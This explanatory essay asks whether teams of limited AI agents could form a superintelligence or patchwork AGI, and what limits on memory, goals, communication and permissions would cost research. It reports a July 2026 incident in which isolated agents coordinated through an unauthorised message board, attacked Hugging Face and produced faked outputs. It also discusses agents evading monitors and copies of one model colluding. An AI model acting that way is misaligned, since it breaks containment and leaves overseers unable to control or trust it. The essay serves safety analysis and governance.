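In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year of non-stop thinking in about 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today, across many very general fields. No single member has to be cleverer than a person. A quality superintelligence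 is at least as fast as a person and thinks far better, much as people think better than chimpanzees, which couldn't produce a theory of infection however many of them there were.

Bostrom expected collective superintelligence to do best on problems that split into parts, and today's agent teams suit the same kind of problem. A quality superintelligence might solve some problems no collective could. But he thought any of the three forms (speed, collective or quality) could eventually develop the technology to create the other two, so a society that built only the collective kind might not be safe from the others for long.

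Genewein and colleagues deliberately do not distinguish between one system and many. Their definition allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. In virtually every field, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it should take at most a tenth of the time they do. A group of limited systems that met this standard would count as a superintelligence.

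### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI, which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents that each fall short of it. They call this patchwork AGI. In their example, a team of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. A network with enough kinds of agents might be able to do almost any task.

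Such a network could form without anyone planning it. Cheap specialised agents are good enough for most jobs, so companies have a reason to buy them instead of the most powerful model. Common protocols let agents from different makers find each other and exchange work. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network to stay sparse while connecting agents is expensive. If connecting them becomes nearly free, or someone introduces a much better orchestrator, general ability could appear suddenly.

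A powerful system made of many limited ones would be hard to recognise because there is no single model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest checking whether the network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of mental work, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Many biomedical teams already do things their members can't. For example, GPT-4o needed AlphaFold to design nanobodies, and AlphaFold couldn't have planned the project. The range of tasks is therefore the more useful part of the test.

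A patchwork AGI can also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire technicians only to handle cells and mice, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the whole as AGI in a weaker sense. If scientists set the objectives, it is closer to an ordinary laboratory with good software. Two laboratories with the same staff and agents could therefore be classified differently, depending on who sets the objectives.

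Genewein and colleagues describe a similar route from AGI to superintelligence, through automated companies or markets of agents. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others, while a coordinating agent could exchange messages with every member directly. But they leave open whether copies of one model can achieve what a varied group of specialists can. The evidence on correlated errors gives some reason to doubt that they can when the group has to judge a hypothesis, and less reason when it mainly has a lot of work to do.

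### When a group counts as one agent

A group can be very capable without having a goal of its own. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test based only on behaviour. A group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal predicts what it will do. The goal must help predict the group's behaviour, because anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and such a description predicts nothing.

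Jørgensen and colleagues' simplest example is a common machine-learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither is trained to maximise the reward itself, but they prove that the pair behaves like one agent that maximises it. A drug laboratory could build something similar from two narrow models by training a molecule generator to propose molecules that a toxicity predictor rates as low in toxicity, and updating the predictor with laboratory results. Together the models would act like an agent that pursues low toxicity, though one that can only propose molecules.

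Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new choice by treating the country as a single agent. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, these predictions had 88.6% less error when countries adopted the median vote and 9.3% more when one randomly chosen citizen decided. So whether a group acts like a single agent depends partly on the rules for combining its members' choices, which the designer of an agent team can choose.

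They also prove that parts can't together form an agent in any meaningful sense if each part keeps the same way of responding however anyone changes the rest of the system. The proof needs a technical condition, roughly that the description of the whole keeps different inputs to the parts distinct.

### 200 tools, a drug team and 10,000 experts

Suppose a biologist has 200 programs that predict things such as protein shapes, binding and toxicity. Each gives the same answer to the same question whatever the other 199 do, so the theorem applies, and the collection has no goal. The programs contain plenty of knowledge, but the biologist does all the planning. Retraining the programs on one another's outputs would break the theorem's assumption, and so would adding an agent that decides which program to run next. With that agent, the whole system would be about as good at planning as the agent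 is.

Suppose a chief agent directs ten specialist agents in a search for a drug to treat lung scarring. If a gene database goes offline, the chief agent sends a specialist to another database, and if a target looks dangerous, the team drops it. Someone who knows the team's goal can predict these changes, so the team is probably a collective agent. It still isn't a superintelligence or a patchwork AGI, because it works on one kind of problem, a person sets the question, and it stops when it has written its report. But these restrictions come from its instructions and permissions, so if the specialists run on a general base model, the same team could do quite different work for another user.

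Suppose 10,000 agents, each as good as a human expert in most fields, share a memory and a budget for a year. An agent can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while a person works about 2,000, so at human speed the group does roughly 44,000 expert-years of work. Genewein and colleagues' standard comes to 200,000 expert-years if "tens of thousands" is taken as 20,000. The group would reach that at five times human speed.

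This counts only hours and leaves out duplicated work, poor coordination and shared mistakes, all of which could be large. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested coordination among at most nine agents, so their results are little guide to 10,000. Still, calling this group limited AI would be misleading. Its members match human experts, but they work for a year with their own budget, which is far more autonomy than a moderately capable system has. The group also fits Bostrom's description of a collective superintelligence quite well.

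Such a group might also become dangerous before it became very useful to medicine. Its medical research would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover, but hacking, persuasion and much of AI research happen on computers, where a larger and faster group can make progress without these delays. The bottlenecks that limit its medical output would therefore do little to limit the harm it could cause.

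### Do tools become agents?

A laboratory that starts with 200 tools may later move to agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers an AI that predicts which chemicals will make useful drugs while doctors run the trials and make the decisions. He thinks people will keep replacing such tools with agents, for economic reasons and because agents learn better.

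The economic argument is that competitors will remove human supervisors because they cause delay. If a supervisor accounts for half the time that a process takes, even an instant AI can only double its speed. People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. In chess contests where people teamed up with computers, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

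Gwern's second argument is that an agent can choose what to learn from. A tool trained on a fixed set of molecules is limited to them, while an agent can choose the experiment from which it would learn the most. GPT-5 did this when it used each round of protein recipes to choose the next. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent with enough data to learn when acting is useless can do at least as well as any tool, because it can always restrict itself to answering questions. The proof concerns only performance, and an agent that can do more than a tool can also do more harm.

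Drexler rejects the idea that many capable services must merge into one agent. He argues that clients can choose between rival services, which would make no sense if the services were a single entity, and that fixed programs can't negotiate with each other. He also expects cost to keep each service to its task, with "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But he acknowledges that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

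The systems laboratories have built since then partly support both Drexler and Gwern. AlphaFold and the best binder-design programs are still tools, and nobody has needed to give them goals. The general models that use them have become agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an article on the website If Anyone Builds It that argues against treating AI as a harmless tool, says this is partly because users want agents and building them makes business sense. Gwern was therefore largely right that agents would take over the decisions between one tool and the next. Drexler's argument from cost has held up less well, because prompting a general model is now often the cheapest way to build a service.

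The economic pressure to remove human reviewers is weaker in medicine than in Gwern's example of high-speed share trading. If reviewers take four weeks over each of five decisions in a 12-year drug programme, removing these reviews saves about 3% of the time. The pressure is stronger in early research with robots, where an experiment may take only hours.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a computer-security test communicated through an unauthorised message board, and many of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, which tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the board and 700 that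 joined the attack.

Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, which would be hard to predict from each agent's own task. A group of capable agents can therefore start to act together even if no one designed it to, and separate containers may not prevent this. The incident is weaker evidence about networks of varied specialists, because most of the activity came from a single internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. It also doesn't show that the group was superintelligent. The agents acted on a mistaken belief about how the test's scoring program would treat them, and the faked outputs the investigators saw were easy to notice.

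The incident is not evidence that narrow tools would do the same, because a program that predicts protein shapes can't write to a message board. But a laboratory that replaces its narrow tools with general agents can no longer rely on that limit.

### Reading, limiting and switching off the parts

Supporters of limited AI can reply that a collection of systems is easier to control than a single large model. Engineers can inspect each system separately, restrict its data and permissions, and switch it off. They can also read the messages between systems, while the numbers inside a neural network are mostly unintelligible. Drexler points out that controls on what goes into and out of a component work even if nobody understands its internals, since it can't pass on information it doesn't have. For example, a toxicity checker that never receives patients' names can't reveal them.

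The July incident partly supports this reply. The investigators could reconstruct much of what happened from about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. But readable messages are useful only if someone knows where to look and reads them in time, and Greenblatt mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

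The volume of messages also makes the agents hard to monitor. If each of 10,000 agents sent 50 messages a day, and a person could check one a minute for eight hours, the laboratory would need more than 1,000 people to read them all. It would have to use AI for most of the reading, and an AI with the same base model as the agents might overlook the same problems. Switching off one agent at a time also does little if the others can take over its work, so the laboratory needs a way to stop all the agents at once and freeze their shared memory and budget.

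Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that advanced intelligence will be social anyway, so the real task is to govern it. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy his accounts helped to run. They report that even single reasoning models improve by simulating debates between different points of view.

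Evans and colleagues want AI institutions in which fixed roles check one another, as a judge, lawyers and a jury do in court. In a drug project, one group of agents might propose molecules, another try to prove them unsafe, and a third control the money, with people in some of the roles. This is a sensible way to organise a team, but Evans and colleagues also argue that who fills a role matters less than whether they can perform it. That is doubtful when copies of one model fill all the roles, because the copies may cooperate where they should compete. The argument of Evans and colleagues also weakens the case for a swarm as an alternative to a superintelligence, because if a superintelligence will be a society of agents, the two proposals may be the same.

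### What the limits would cost

A collection of AI systems stays bounded only if the limits apply to the whole collection as well as to each member. Agents can now copy themselves and form their own teams, as Evans and colleagues describe, so a small allowance for each agent can add up to a large total. A limit on spending isn't enough either, because Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for 10,000 agents today would pay for 160,000 in two years.

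| What to limit | A workable rule | Loss to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Agents start each task afresh, and only checked results enter the common record | Agents repeat failures that nobody recorded and lose half-formed ideas |
| Goals | One question, with a fixed budget and end date | Nobody follows up an unexpected finding outside the question |
| Communication | Standard forms, sent through one channel that keeps a log | Observations that fit no form disappear |
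| Permissions | A person approves purchases, new copies and outside connections | Work stops while the agents wait |
| The whole collection | A cap on agents and total computing power, and one switch for everything | Agents can explore fewer possibilities at once |

Of the possible limits on agents, restricting their permissions would probably hinder most biology research the least. Waiting a day for approval lengthens a 14-day experiment on cells by about 7%, but makes a six-hour robot experiment take five times as long. For fast experiments, people could approve a range of recipes in advance. Tomašev and colleagues would also keep agents off the open internet, give them outside data only through vetted connections, and have people check any output that could affect the real world. Agents that read papers and analyse existing data would lose little from these restrictions.

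Drexler suggests monitoring which services a system requests. A program that organises food production doesn't need instructions for making a nerve poison, so a request for them should trigger a warning. The same warning would be less useful in a drug laboratory, where a toxicity team may ask about nerve poisons every week.

Limits on memory and communication do more harm, though how much depends on the task. Agents that extract results from 50,000 trial records don't need to remember earlier records or communicate with each other. But AutoScientists' agents depended on their shared log and forum, and agents trying to explain how a tumour spreads would probably need to share even more.

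A laboratory could measure how much agents lose without a common memory by giving the same team the same problem with and without one. If the difference is large, the laboratory could let a dozen agents remember and talk freely for a month under close supervision, while the other thousands communicate only through forms and start each task afresh. The dozen would miss some connections that 10,000 might have found, but people could still read most of what they wrote to each other.
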